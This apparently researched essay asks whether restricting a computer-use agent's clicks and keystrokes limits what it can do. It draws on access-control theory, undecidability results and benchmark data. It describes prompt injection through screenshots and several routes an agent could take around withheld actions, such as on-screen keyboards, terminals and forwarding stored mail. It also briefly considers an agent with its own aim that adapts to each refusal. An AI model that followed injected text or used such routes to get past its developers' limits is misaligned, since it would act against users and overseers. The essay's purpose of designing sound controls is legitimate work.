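# Can limits on clicks, keystrokes and other basic actions bound what a computer-use agent can do?

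## What is a computer-use agent, and where can limits be placed on it?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software by looking at the screen and sending mouse and keyboard input. It uses the same windows, menus and forms as a person does, so it can run an old accounting package that has no programming interface. Google's guide for developers, *Computer use*, lists repetitive form filling and gathering prices and reviews from online shops as typical jobs.

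The agent acts through a short list of basic actions, such as left-clicking a point on the screen, typing a string or pressing a key combination. Each of these is an action primitive, and an agent's full set of primitives, with their parameters, is its action space. This list is an attractive place for a safety limit because it is short and the developer controls it. However, an agent that cannot type may still be able to write an email, because simple actions combine and the programs on a desktop pass data and commands to one another.

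### The agent loop

The model never touches the computer directly. Between the two stands the harness, the software that carries out the model's requested actions and can refuse them. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the reference page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out the exchange with a small task, saving a picture of a cat to the desktop:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request together with the actions it may ask for.
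2. The model answers with one or more actions. Partway through the task this might be a left click at the point (512, 742), to open the browser, followed by a screenshot.
3. The harness turns each request into a real mouse or keyboard event, inside a virtual machine or container, and collects the results. A screenshot yields an image; for a click a bare "OK" is enough.
4. The model receives the results, looks at the new screen, and either asks for more actions or replies in plain text, which ends the loop.

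Anthropic's sample code also stops after ten rounds unless the developer sets a different limit. OpenAI and Google describe the same cycle for their own models.

Every action therefore passes through code that the developer runs. That code can block a requested action or require a person to approve it first, regardless of how the model behaves. OpenAI tells developers that "the model's request to act is not user permission."

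However, the harness has little information to work with. A request to click at (512, 742) specifies a pixel in the latest screenshot but not the button under it, so a harness that looks only at the request cannot tell Cancel from Delete. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of the field, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that a click is a low-level action with little meaning of its own, but can still be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation.

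### The actions on offer

Anthropic's current toolset has 17 members, all of them on by default.

| Group | Members | What the model can specify |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | `screenshot`, `zoom` | For `zoom`, the corners of the region to enlarge |
| Pointing | `left_click`, `right_click`, `middle_click`, `double_click`, `triple_click`, `left_click_drag`, `mouse_move`, `left_mouse_down`, `left_mouse_up`, `cursor_position`, `scroll` | Screen coordinates for most; direction and amount for `scroll`; for clicks, drags and scrolls also modifier keys to hold, such as Shift or Ctrl |
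| Typing | `type`, `key`, `hold_key` | Any string for `type`; any key or combination for `key`, up to 100 times; a key or combination and up to 300 seconds for `hold_key` |
| Waiting | `wait` | Up to 300 seconds |

The members differ greatly in how much they let an agent do. `cursor_position` only reports where the pointer is, while `key` can press Return, save a file with Ctrl+S or switch windows with Alt+Tab. The groups also overlap, so the agent can still hold Ctrl during a click even if a developer withholds all three typing members.

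Developers can withhold members of the toolset through a setting named `configs`, which Anthropic's *Tool reference* describes. The model does not receive a disabled member, and if it calls one anyway, the harness should return an error. The interface rejects a configuration that disables all 17 members. Anthropic adds new members only in a new dated version of the toolset, so a developer's reduced list does not grow unless the developer adopts that version.

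Apart from an option about when tool definitions load, each member can only be turned on or off, so no configuration can allow `key` for Return and forbid it for Alt+Tab. A developer who wants that distinction has to inspect the parameters in the harness. Anthropic does not present the setting as a safety measure, and its worked example turns off `zoom` for an environment that cannot produce zoomed images. Its main security precautions are a virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, no access to sensitive data such as logins, an allowlist of internet domains, and a human to confirm consequential steps. Disabling a mouse button also does little to limit an agent that has a command line. Anthropic's opening example gives the model a command line and a text editor as well as the mouse and keyboard, and Anthropic says that Claude typically uses them together.

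The other two large vendors, OpenAI and Google, offer different sets of actions. OpenAI has nine (`click`, `double_click`, `drag`, `move`, `scroll`, `keypress`, `type`, `wait` and `screenshot`) and tells developers to reject unsupported actions in their own code. Google has 17 for desktops, 20 for browsers and 10 for Android phones. The browser list includes a `navigate` action that goes straight to a given address, and the phone list includes an action that opens an application by name. Developers can withhold individual actions with the `excluded_predefined_functions` parameter. Google also separates `press_key`, for one key, from `hotkey`, for a combination, so a developer can remove combinations and keep ordinary keys. The developer also has to remove `key_down`, because otherwise the agent could still enter a combination by holding Ctrl down and pressing another key.

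All of this assumes an interface made of basic actions, which is no longer the only kind. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends that developers let the model write code instead. A single request then contains a script, which can move the mouse, loop, and choose its next step based on what it finds. Because there is no list of actions to trim, the limits go in the environment that runs the script, where OpenAI tells developers to enforce permissions.

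### What the agent's session can already do

An agent that runs inside a person's logged-in session has that session's permissions. If the browser is logged in to a bank, the bank treats the agent's clicks as the customer's. Permissions that an agent has only because of where it runs are called ambient authority.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) explain in *Capability Myths Demolished*, a paper on the theory of access control, why ordinary systems grant access so broadly. Many systems give each file or other resource a list of who may use it. These lists would be hard to keep current if they named running programs, which start and stop all the time, so in practice they name user accounts. Such systems therefore treat a word processor and an AI agent running under the same account as the same party.

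The principle of least privilege, by contrast, holds that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs, chiefly to limit the damage from an accident or error. In *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) judge that computer-use agents violate this principle because they hold permissions comparable to the user's own. Shortening the action list does not by itself fix this because, as Chen and colleagues stress, the action the model selects differs from the permission the system exercises. An agent limited to five basic actions can still reach the payroll if its session has full access to it.

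### Three sources of harm

Some harm is accidental. The agent can misread a label, or a window can move between the screenshot and the click, so that the click lands on something else. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes the outcome of an action without checking it.

An agent can also go wrong through prompt injection, in which it mistakes text or images in the material it reads for instructions. OpenAI's examples include extra instructions inserted into a web page and interface elements that imitate messages from the user or the system. Computer-use agents are highly vulnerable to this because the user's own documents and a stranger's web page reach the model through the same screenshots. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a developer guide to a related product, describes everything a page supplies as untrusted input. Anthropic has trained its models to resist injections and by default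 runs classifiers over what the tools return. When a classifier flags a likely injection, it steers the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. Google offers a detector that blocks execution, but developers have to turn it on. Anthropic concedes that Claude will still in some circumstances follow commands found in content against the user's instructions, and it keeps its other precautions in place.

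The remaining source of risk is an agent that has read the screen correctly and has not been deceived, but pursues an aim of its own that the user does not share. Google's safety advice on computer use lists untrusted content and errors as the risks and omits this case.

A limit that works well against an agent's mistakes may do very little against a planted injection or an agent with its own aim. An agent that makes a mistake is not trying to get around the limit, although it may look for another route when one is blocked so that it can finish the job. Someone who plants an injection is trying to get around it and can study the product beforehand, but usually has to write the instructions without seeing the victim's screen. An agent with its own aim sees the screen in every round and can adapt to each refusal.

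### Four places for a limit

Suppose a company wants its agent to read email but never send it. The company can place that limit on the primitive (such as a click or keystroke), on the application that receives it, on the meaning of the action, or on the action's effect.

At the level of primitive actions, the company withholds `type` and `key`. The harness can enforce this limit easily and exactly because it doesn't have to interpret the screen. For the same reason, the limit blocks a harmless inbox search along with the message.

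A limit on the application would let the agent type in the spreadsheet but block its input while the mail program is in front. Website allowlists are limits of this kind, and some products now sort applications into tiers with different permitted actions. To enforce these limits, the harness must identify which program will receive the input. The agent could still send mail through any program the company did not think to restrict.

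Semantic controls restrict actions according to what they mean. Google's current models come with safety policies for seven kinds of action, including payments, messages, new accounts and changes to files. When the model requests an action, its reply may also label that action as allowed, needing confirmation, or blocked. OpenAI similarly sets different requirements for different actions. The user must take over for the last step of a password change, must confirm the deletion of data at the moment it happens, and can approve a file upload in advance. Such schemes are useful because, as Gong and colleagues explain, rules that always permit or always deny an operation ignore its context. For example, deleting a file that the user named is different from deleting one that nobody mentioned. The drawback is that semantic controls depend on judgments about what actions mean, and those judgments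 can be wrong.

Outcome-based controls apply to the effect itself, either when data changes or leaves the machine, or afterwards. For example, the company's mail server could refuse outgoing messages from the agent's account. One of OpenAI's recipes runs the agent's desktop in a container that cannot reach external sites, other containers or the host's network. The container blocks these connections whether the agent clicks, types or runs a script.

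A developer can combine these limits. In a sample program from OpenAI, the model has to reveal the pickup details on a fictional parcel page. Of the nine actions, the harness accepts only screenshots and left clicks without modifier keys. A click must also fall inside the rectangle of the one control that reveals the details, and the harness checks the rectangle again just before clicking, in case the page has moved. The program also blocks the page's network requests. Allowing only left clicks restricts the agent rather little by itself, since on an ordinary desktop the same rule would let it press any button it could see.

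### Three senses of "bound"

A limit can bound an agent in the sense that no sequence of permitted actions produces a particular effect. The container without a network comes close to this for file uploads. The limit holds for every kind of agent, mistaken or hostile, as long as the container has no flaw.

A bound can also mean that an effect becomes slower or harder to achieve. If a developer withholds `left_click_drag` from Anthropic's toolset, the agent can still drag by using `left_mouse_down`, `mouse_move` and `left_mouse_up`, but this takes several requests instead of one. The longer route gives the agent more chances to fail, and a cap on the number of rounds may end the attempt. Evidence that agents do worse without some action supports a bound only in this sense. It doesn't show that an agent with time to keep trying would fail.

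Lastly, a limit can make an effect easier to notice. Google advises developers to log the prompts, the screenshots, the actions the model suggested and the actions the harness ran. If a limit makes an agent use a long series of clicks in place of a single shortcut, the series looks odd to anyone who reads that log. Noticing is more useful when the effect can be undone. Someone who finds a misplaced file the next morning can move it back, but may not be able to recover a payment.

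## Does removing an action shrink what an agent can reach?

Removing an action can permanently prevent an agent from achieving an effect, or it can change only the number of steps required, depending on what the remaining actions can do in combination.

### Reachable effects

Here, the state of a machine means everything about it at one moment, including its files, open windows, clipboard contents and logged-in accounts. The state must also include connected services, because a payment can change the bank's records without changing the desktop. An action primitive with its parameters filled in, such as a left click at (512, 742), is a function from one state to the next. The same click can open a browser in one state and delete a file in another.

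Let *A* be the set of actions an agent has and *s* the state it starts in. Its reachable states, R(*A*, *s*), are all the states it can get to from *s* through a finite sequence of actions in *A*. This set is called the closure of *s* under the actions. An effect such as "the payroll file has left the machine" corresponds to a set of states, and the agent can bring it about if R(*A*, *s*) contains any of them. Machines also change by themselves, for example when mail arrives, so a cautious analysis counts a state as reachable if the agent could get there under some course of outside events.

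Removing an action never lets an agent reach anything new, since every sequence of the remaining actions was already available. But the agent may still be able to reach everything it could before. Suppose that wherever it could have used the removed action, some sequence of the remaining actions gives the same result. Then replacing each use of the removed action with such a sequence leads to the same final state. For example, an agent without `left_click_drag` can press the mouse button, move the mouse and release the button. The substitute doesn't have to reproduce the whole state. If an agent is sending an email, an extra window left open afterwards makes little difference as long as the email is sent.

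### The cut condition

States can be drawn as points and actions as arrows between them. Removing an action deletes every arrow labeled with it. An effect becomes unreachable exactly when every route to it from the starting state included at least one deleted arrow. Graph theorists call such a set of arrows a cut, so an action limit bounds an effect in the strict sense only if the deleted arrows form a cut.

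Because the condition covers all routes, it is much easier to disprove than to establish. A single case of the agent sending mail without `type` would refute the bound, but even many failed attempts would not prove it. Testing actions one at a time can also mislead. If a developer withholds only one of `type`, `key` and `hold_key`, the agent can still enter letters with the other two, so withholding any one of them seems useless. Withholding all three would stop the agent from writing if the desktop offered no other source of text.

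*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026), a formal treatment of AI systems built from separate capabilities, gives a procedure for finding everything within reach. It uses rules of the form "anyone who has all of these capabilities can obtain those". The procedure starts from what the agent has, adds the result of every rule whose conditions hold, and repeats until nothing new appears. For the company that wants its agent to read email but never send it, the rules might be:

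- Keystrokes give text in a message.
- Clicks and an on-screen keyboard give text in a message.
- Clicks, the mail program and text give a new outgoing message.
- Clicks, the mail program and a stored message give a forwarded message, with a recipient from the address book.

The agent starts with clicks, the mail program, an on-screen keyboard and a stored message, but no keystrokes. The first round of the procedure adds text and the forwarded message, the second adds the new outgoing message, and the third adds nothing, so the procedure stops. If the company also removes the on-screen keyboard, the agent can no longer write text or a new message, but it can still send mail by forwarding the stored message.

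The procedure never removes a capability once the agent has gained it, although closing a window on a real desktop can do so. It therefore overestimates the agent's reach, which is the safer error in a safety estimate. A missing rule is worse because it leads to an underestimate, and a complete list of rules for a desktop full of commercial software would be very hard to write.

Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, removed every tool named for an effect from a coding agent with a command line, and the agent could still reach five of ten effects through the command line. In a separate test, Takashita planted eight holes in a trading application. A check that followed the paths through the code caught all eight, while the existing list of forbidden strings caught two. The tests covered only one agent and one application, with holes the tester chose, so the results show that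 the gap exists but not how large it usually is.

The paths also have to include those that are not open yet. In a small example from Takashita, four nodes form two pairs, {0, 1} and {2, 3}. At even steps the only links are 0–1 and 2–3, and at odd steps they are 0–2 and 1–3. Someone who inspects the network at an even step sees no connection between the pairs, yet node 0 can reach node 3 in two steps through node 1. Similarly, a Share button on a desktop may exist only after the agent has opened a menu, so a harness that judges the agent's reach from the current screenshot will miss it.

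### A keyboard made of clicks

The on-screen keyboard in the example exists on Macs as Apple's Accessibility Keyboard, which lets users enter text and control the computer without a physical keyboard. How much could an agent write with such a keyboard if it could only left-click?

According to *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, Anthropic's guide to screen control from the command line, a 16-inch MacBook Pro captures an image of 3456 by 2234 pixels, which the software reduces to about 1372 by 887 before passing it to the model. A click can therefore land on 1372 × 887 = 1,216,964 positions. Choosing one of them takes log₂(1,216,964) ≈ 20.2 bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

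Most of those positions are duplicates, because every pixel inside a button does the same thing. If an on-screen keyboard has 80 keys and fills a third of the image, each key covers about 5,000 positions that all produce the same character, and a click on the keyboard carries only log₂ 80, or about 6.3 bits. The agent can still write anything with such clicks, and a message of 40 lower-case characters takes 40 of them and carries up to 253 bits.

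Without `type`, the message takes more actions to write, so a cap on the number of actions can prevent the agent from sending it. Suppose that opening a message, choosing a recipient and pressing Send take six clicks. With `type`, the whole job takes seven actions, since one action enters all 40 characters. Without it, the job takes 46, since each character needs its own action. A cap of 20 actions would let the agent send the message with `type` but not without it.

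A cap of *n* actions blocks an effect exactly when the shortest sequence that produces it is longer than *n*. Removing an action can lengthen that sequence but never shorten it. So even if a removal leaves every effect reachable, it can still help set a strict bound when a developer combines it with a cap.

The cap has to count individual actions, though. The ten-round limit in Anthropic's sample code may allow far more than ten clicks, because one round can contain several actions. A cap on each session also fails if the mail program saves drafts, because the agent can write half the message today and the rest tomorrow. The developer would have to count actions across sessions or reset the machine between them. The cap must also be lower than the number of actions in the shortest route, which may not be the obvious one. For example, a keyboard that suggests whole words lets the agent enter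 several letters with one click.

Even a well-designed cap mainly keeps an agent from writing something long. It does much less to prevent the agent from moving or destroying existing data, because that takes few actions. With 20 actions, the agent can still send 14 characters, enough for many passwords. It can also forward a message with a 10-megabyte attachment in about six clicks, and deleting a folder may take only two or three.

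An agent's behaviour is also hard to test in full, even with a small cap on actions. With 80 choices at each click, there are about 10¹⁹ sequences of ten clicks.

### Operating a computer with one switch

Many people with severe physical disabilities operate a whole computer with a single switch, which may be a large button or a tube that responds to breath. Apple's *Use Switch Control on Mac* describes the system built into macOS, which highlights items on the screen one after another. The user presses the switch when the right one lights up. The items include an on-screen keyboard, the pointer, the menu bar and the Dock, which is used to open applications.

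One key is enough to click anywhere on the screen. In macOS switch control, that key is the space bar by default, according to AbilityNet's *How to use switches to control your computer in macOS 26 Tahoe*. After the user selects the pointer option, a vertical line moves across the screen until a press stops it, and then a horizontal line does the same. The pointer moves to where the lines cross and clicks there. A space bar press has no coordinate parameters, so the timing of the two presses determines the location. On a 1372 by 887 image, perfect timing would supply about 10.4 bits with the first press and 9.8 with the second, the same 20.2 bits as a direct click.

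Typing this way is slow. Suppose the software scans an 80-key keyboard as eight rows of ten, highlighting each row in turn and then each key in the chosen row. Each key takes two presses and an average of ten highlights. At one second per highlight, a 40-character message takes nearly seven minutes, compared with a few seconds for a fast typist.

An AI agent would find the gliding lines difficult because they keep moving while the model decides. But if a second switch is assigned to "Move to next item", the user can turn off automatic scanning and step through the items at any pace. Two keys, one for "next" and one for "select", are then enough even for an agent that takes a minute over each decision. Judged only by its length, this list of two actions would look much more restrictive than it is.

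Apple's Switch Control lets a user operate their other Apple devices from the computer if the devices share a Wi-Fi network and an account. A user can also assign a script to a switch, so that a single press runs the whole script.

All this power comes from the software that interprets the presses. On a Mac with Switch Control off, the space bar mostly types spaces. Switch Control is turned on in System Settings, and AbilityNet notes that macOS may ask for a password. An agent that can't enter text could get stuck there, unless it started with the on-screen keyboard already open. The same list of actions can therefore let an agent reach much more on one machine than on another. Switch access proves that a few inputs can operate a computer that has been set up for them, but not that they can operate any computer.

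### What other programs do on the agent's behalf

Switch Control is one of many programs that do more for a user than the input suggests. *Paradigm Regained*, a paper on access control by Miller and Shapiro, describes such cases by separating permission from authority. A permission determines what a program may do directly to an object. Authority covers every effect the program can cause, including through other programs.

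In their example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. If Alice is allowed to talk to Bob and sends him copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission. His authority depends on who can communicate with whom and on what Alice chooses to do, so the file's own settings don't show it.

An agent's authority, meaning the effects it can reach, can extend beyond the actions it has permission to take. Before a user approves certain applications, Anthropic's screen-control software warns that Terminal is equivalent to shell access, meaning full use of the command line, and that Finder, the Mac's file manager, can read or write any file. Permission to click in Finder may therefore give an agent authority over every document the user has.

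Miller and Shapiro trace much excess authority to the way programs refer to things. They compare two Unix commands that copy a file. `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives `cp` two file names. Because these could name any of the user's files, `cp` needs access to all of them. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat` already open. On ordinary systems `cat` also runs with the user's full authority, but it could do this job with access to only those two files.

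A click resembles the file names given to `cp`. It picks out a place on the screen, and whatever is there acts with the authority of the user's session. Shortening the list of actions limits how the agent can select things on the screen but leaves that authority unchanged.

A program can also mistakenly use its own permissions on behalf of a user who lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Staff gave the company's compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The compiler also let users specify a file for debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records.

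Hardy considers whether the compiler should have checked the file name. It could not refuse every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing the system directory would have blocked people with legitimate access to it. Refusing the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to update the check for each new one. He argues the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and could not specify which it was using. He proposes using a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use, much like the open files handed to `cat`.

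Any desktop program can become such a deputy for an agent that can operate it. The agent can become one too, because it has its user's authority and reads text from strangers. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) formally defines freedom from confused deputy attacks and relates it to information-flow integrity, the requirement that untrusted input must not influence trusted data. Prompt injection violates this requirement when text from a web page influences a click in the user's bank account.

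Hardy's story also shows that a correct analysis can become outdated. The compiler's code for writing output was sound when its programmers wrote it, and became unsafe only when someone later gave the compiler a new permission. Similarly, an update to one application can give an agent a new way to reach something, even if the agent's action list hasn't changed.

### Computing the reachable set

If the danger lies in combinations of actions, a developer might want an algorithm that examines them all. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked in *Protection in Operating Systems* whether such an algorithm could exist for access rights. Their model is a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights the subject has over the object. Commands change the table, and each command may first test whether certain rights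 are present.

In their example, Sam uses four commands to create the files Code and Data and to let Joe execute Code and read Data. The reachable tables are those that some finite sequence of commands can produce, which is the same closure as for clicks. A right leaks if a command can put it in a cell that did not contain it, and a starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands leads to a leak.

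Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every system of this kind. Their proof turns the table into a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. A right that a subject has over itself records the symbol in its cell. Another such right marks the position of the machine's reading head and its current internal state.
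3. Each possible move of the machine becomes a command that removes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones.
4. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly if the machine reaches that state.

Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide this for all machines, so none can decide safety for all tables. The commands contain no loops or calculations, so all the computing power comes from running simple permitted steps in sequence.

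An algorithm can decide whether a system is safe if each command is restricted to one basic operation. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that one of the proofs for this case wrongly ignored deletions, which matter because the original definition counts restoring a just-deleted right as a leak. Their corrected proof reaches the same conclusion about how hard the problem is. Harrison and colleagues already considered the case too narrow for realistic systems, and even creating a file in their own example takes two operations. A single click on a desktop Share button can do more than that, creating a link, giving strangers access to it and sending them a notice.

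Real computers are finite, so safety is decidable in principle. But Harrison and colleagues showed that, without commands that create new objects, deciding safety is complete for polynomial space. Such problems can be solved with a moderate amount of memory but probably need exponential time. An algorithm that checked every state of a desktop would be correct but would take too long to be useful.

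Recent work extends these results to AI agents. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, model an agent as a policy that asks a computer to run programs. They construct an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is dangerous means predicting whether the harmless program finishes, which no algorithm can do in general. With finite limits on memory and time, the question becomes decidable but is again complete for polynomial space. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in AI agents, similarly proves that no verifier can decide for every agent whether it will stay within a fixed set of permissions.

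These theorems rule out an exact test that works for every case, but they don't prevent a developer from picking one simple system and proving something about it. Harrison and colleagues stress this, and Miller and Shapiro complain that readers often take the 1976 result to mean that safety is never decidable. The textbook chapter *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* recounts that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system that same year whose safety an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size.

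A developer can also accept a test that is sometimes too cautious. Miller and Shapiro describe one that returns either a reliable "no" or a "maybe", based only on which programs are connected, directly or through others, and not on what they are likely to do. In the systems they favour, a program can gain access to an object only through an existing connection, so two groups with no link between them can never acquire one. If an agent runs in a container with no link to the outside, the test can return "no" for whether a file can leave, without predicting any clicks. On an ordinary desktop, where most programs can open files and many can open links, the same test would return "maybe" for almost every question.

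### One-instruction computers

A processor can lose nearly all of its instructions and still carry out any computation. Processors normally offer hundreds of instructions, but Dolan showed in *mov is Turing-complete* that one of them, `mov`, which copies data between places, is enough, given a single jump at the end that restarts the program. `mov` cannot compare two values directly, so the program uses them as addresses. It writes 0 at the first address and 1 at the second, then reads the first again. If it finds a 1, the two values are equal.

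Attackers have exploited the same principle. Operating systems had begun to mark each area of memory as either writable or executable, so that an attacker could not insert new code and run it. Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues showed in *Return-Oriented Programming* that an attacker who controls a program can instead chain together short pieces of code already in memory. The technique doesn't need to call any functions, so it isn't prevented by removing certain functions from the standard library, which had seemed a way to weaken such attacks. Other defences looked for the return instructions that linked the pieces. In *Return-Oriented Programming without Returns*, Checkoway, Davi and colleagues then built equivalent attacks that used no return instructions.

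The precedents do not prove that an agent with any useful action can do anything. Dolan says explicitly that his result covers only computation and ignores input and output. The program's input is in memory before it starts, and someone reads the answer from memory afterwards. A `mov` program can calculate the text of any email, but the proof does not show that it can get a network connection, a password or permission to open a file. Return-oriented programs have the same limit. Roemer and colleagues describe the attacker's actions as running with the credentials of the program under attack, so attacking a program that cannot read the payroll does not by itself give the attacker access to it.

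How much an agent can compute, or how many bits it can enter, does not show which effects it can have. An agent that can click only inside an isolated spreadsheet may be able to build very complex formulas and still be unable to send a single character to anyone. If an agent can press only one button and that button is "Confirm transfer", it may be able to empty a bank account even though it cannot calculate anything.

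Roemer and colleagues note that on most platforms an attacker can use a few borrowed steps to load new code and make it executable. The attacker then has all the usual instructions, so the borrowed code doesn't need to support universal computation. Similarly, a desktop agent has no reason to simulate a missing action for long if a few clicks lead to a program that supplies it. A developer who withholds an action should therefore look first for short routes to a command line, a settings panel or an on-screen keyboard.

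Roemer and colleagues recommend control-flow integrity as a more principled defence. It leaves the program all its instructions but restricts where each jump may lead, which can provably prevent an attacker from hijacking the program's flow. OpenAI's parcel-page program similarly accepts clicks only inside one rectangle.

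## How much can agents do with a mouse and keyboard alone?

Current agents complete most short office tasks on a Linux desktop using only screenshots, mouse actions and keystrokes. The theory of composition describes what an agent could do by combining its actions, and benchmarks measure how much of that a particular model does in practice.

### How OSWorld tests an agent

OSWorld, a widely used benchmark, has 369 tasks in nine applications, as *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) recounts. The applications are real programs, such as LibreOffice, the Chrome browser and the image editor GIMP, and they run on a full desktop in a virtual machine. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes the three parts of each task:

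1. An instruction states the user's goal in ordinary language.
2. A saved snapshot of the virtual machine fixes the starting state, including files, open applications and window positions.
3. A script inspects the machine at the end and decides whether the agent succeeded.

In between, the agent receives screenshots and sends mouse movements, clicks, scrolls and keystrokes. The attempt ends when the agent finishes, an application crashes or the agent runs out of steps.

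The script checks only the final state, not how the agent reached it. If the task is to rename a file, the agent can use a menu, a shortcut or a typed command. A pass therefore proves that the goal was reachable from that snapshot with those actions, but a failure does not prove that it was unreachable.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, listed the leading system at 90.2% in August 2026. In the category for models that receive no extra text description of the interface and cannot write code as an action, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in a single run with at most 100 steps per task. Several developers now report scores above the human level, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of agents' speed.

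These tasks take a person a median of about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 longer tasks, with a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent submits an expense claim through an old web portal. It has to follow a tutorial, match receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, and recover the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email may change the task halfway through. The benchmark scores the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, so an agent can earn partial credit without completing the task.

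When the benchmark appeared in June 2026, the best configuration, which used Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned a partial score of 54.8%. Steel.dev's *osworld 2* page, which tracks published results, lists much higher scores for newer models.

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Who ran the test, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
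| GPT-6 Astra | No figure | 72.6% | OpenAI, on the offline subset of tasks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | No figure | 69.2% | Google, on the offline subset, best of three runs |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, in its own harness |

The conditions differ too much for a ranking. The models are also getting faster. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model took roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%.

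Agents' failures are weak evidence of the limits of a mouse and keyboard. In the June tests, agents lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, and guessed when they should have asked the user. But *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), which scored agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals, still lists click mistakes among the typical failures. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on that test and 83.4% on OSWorld.

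Both kinds of failure become rarer as models improve, even if the list of actions stays the same. In Anthropic's own comparison on OSWorld 2.0, which Steel.dev reproduces, the partial score rose from 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 70.6% for Claude Opus 5. A developer who tested an action limit on the older model could have badly underestimated what the newer one would do under it.

### A keyboard includes the terminal

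On an ordinary desktop, an agent that can type can open a terminal window and use the whole command line, even if its action list doesn't include a terminal. In the *OSWorld 2.0* tests, the Claude models acted through Anthropic's computer-use tool, and the other models wrote commands for `pyautogui`, a Python library that moves the mouse and presses keys. Terminal commands made up 24.7% of all actions, compared with 27.4% for clicks and 14.0% for hotkeys.

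Models differ in how much they rely on code, programming interfaces and files. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on these, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on them and the same share on the visible interface. High scores on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would perform on a desktop without a terminal, and even weaker evidence for an agent that can only click.

### Screen against command line

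*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the visible interface. It compares two kinds of agent on 440 tasks in 18 applications, with the same goal, starting state and final check for each task. One kind worked through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and was told not to use a terminal or run code. The other worked from the command line with CLI-Anything, a library of ready-made commands for each application, and was told not to edit files directly. The study ran three models both ways.

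| Model | Passed by screen | Passed by command line | Seconds per task, screen | Seconds per task, command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 456 | 254 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 245 | 209 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 346 | 249 |

Each model passed about twice as many tasks through the screen as through the command line, although it took longer. The comparison is imperfect because the command-line agents ran inside separate products, Codex and Claude Code. The restrictions were also only instructions in the prompt, so nothing in the software prevented an agent from ignoring them.

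The command-line agents did badly mainly because the library was incomplete. Its commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual conditions in the final checks. Zhou and colleagues then used the checks to find and fill the gaps. The score of the best command-line agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, above every screen-based agent. Zhou and colleagues treat 69.3% as an upper bound because the repairs relied on knowledge of the checks.

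They also sorted 80 failed runs from the best agent of each kind by cause. On the command line, 93.8% of the failures came from a missing command or one that did not work as documented. Agents also had to supply details that an application normally fills in, such as the default name of a new object. On the screen, 61.3% of the failures were errors in carrying out a procedure, such as doing steps in the wrong order or skipping a confirmation. In the other 38.7%, the agent could not find the right menu or setting.

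Limiting an agent to a list of named operations, such as "rename track" or "export file", can restrict it tightly, because it cannot perform any operation missing from the list. An agent limited to mouse and keyboard actions can still use nearly everything in the application's menus, although its list may look much more restrictive because it has far fewer entries.

Zhou and colleagues adapted their tasks from *OpenComputer* (2026), which compared the two interfaces on 343 tasks in 14 applications. Screen-based agents also passed more tasks in that comparison, but the command-line agent was much faster, partly because it could run scripts and change files directly.

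*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), a study of phone agents, found that three command-line agents beat three screen-based ones by 27 to 47 percentage points on 45 tasks, with about half as many steps. No screen-based agent passed more than 11% of the tasks that involved moving between apps, perhaps because it saw only one screenshot at each step. But the tasks came from a suite built around the strengths of the command line, and the two groups used different models. The result shows that some jobs suit commands much better, but it is unclear how much of the gap came from the interface.

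*HybridCUA* (2026) reports a better-controlled experiment. Its developers trained two versions of one base model, one with the screen alone and one with a command line as well. Both versions learned from comparable examples, then practiced on identical tasks.

| Stage of training | Success, screen only | Success, both | Steps, screen only | Steps, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 44.2% | 46.0% | 26.3 | 19.8 |
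| After practice with rewards | 50.4% | 53.6% | 22.1 | 14.0 |

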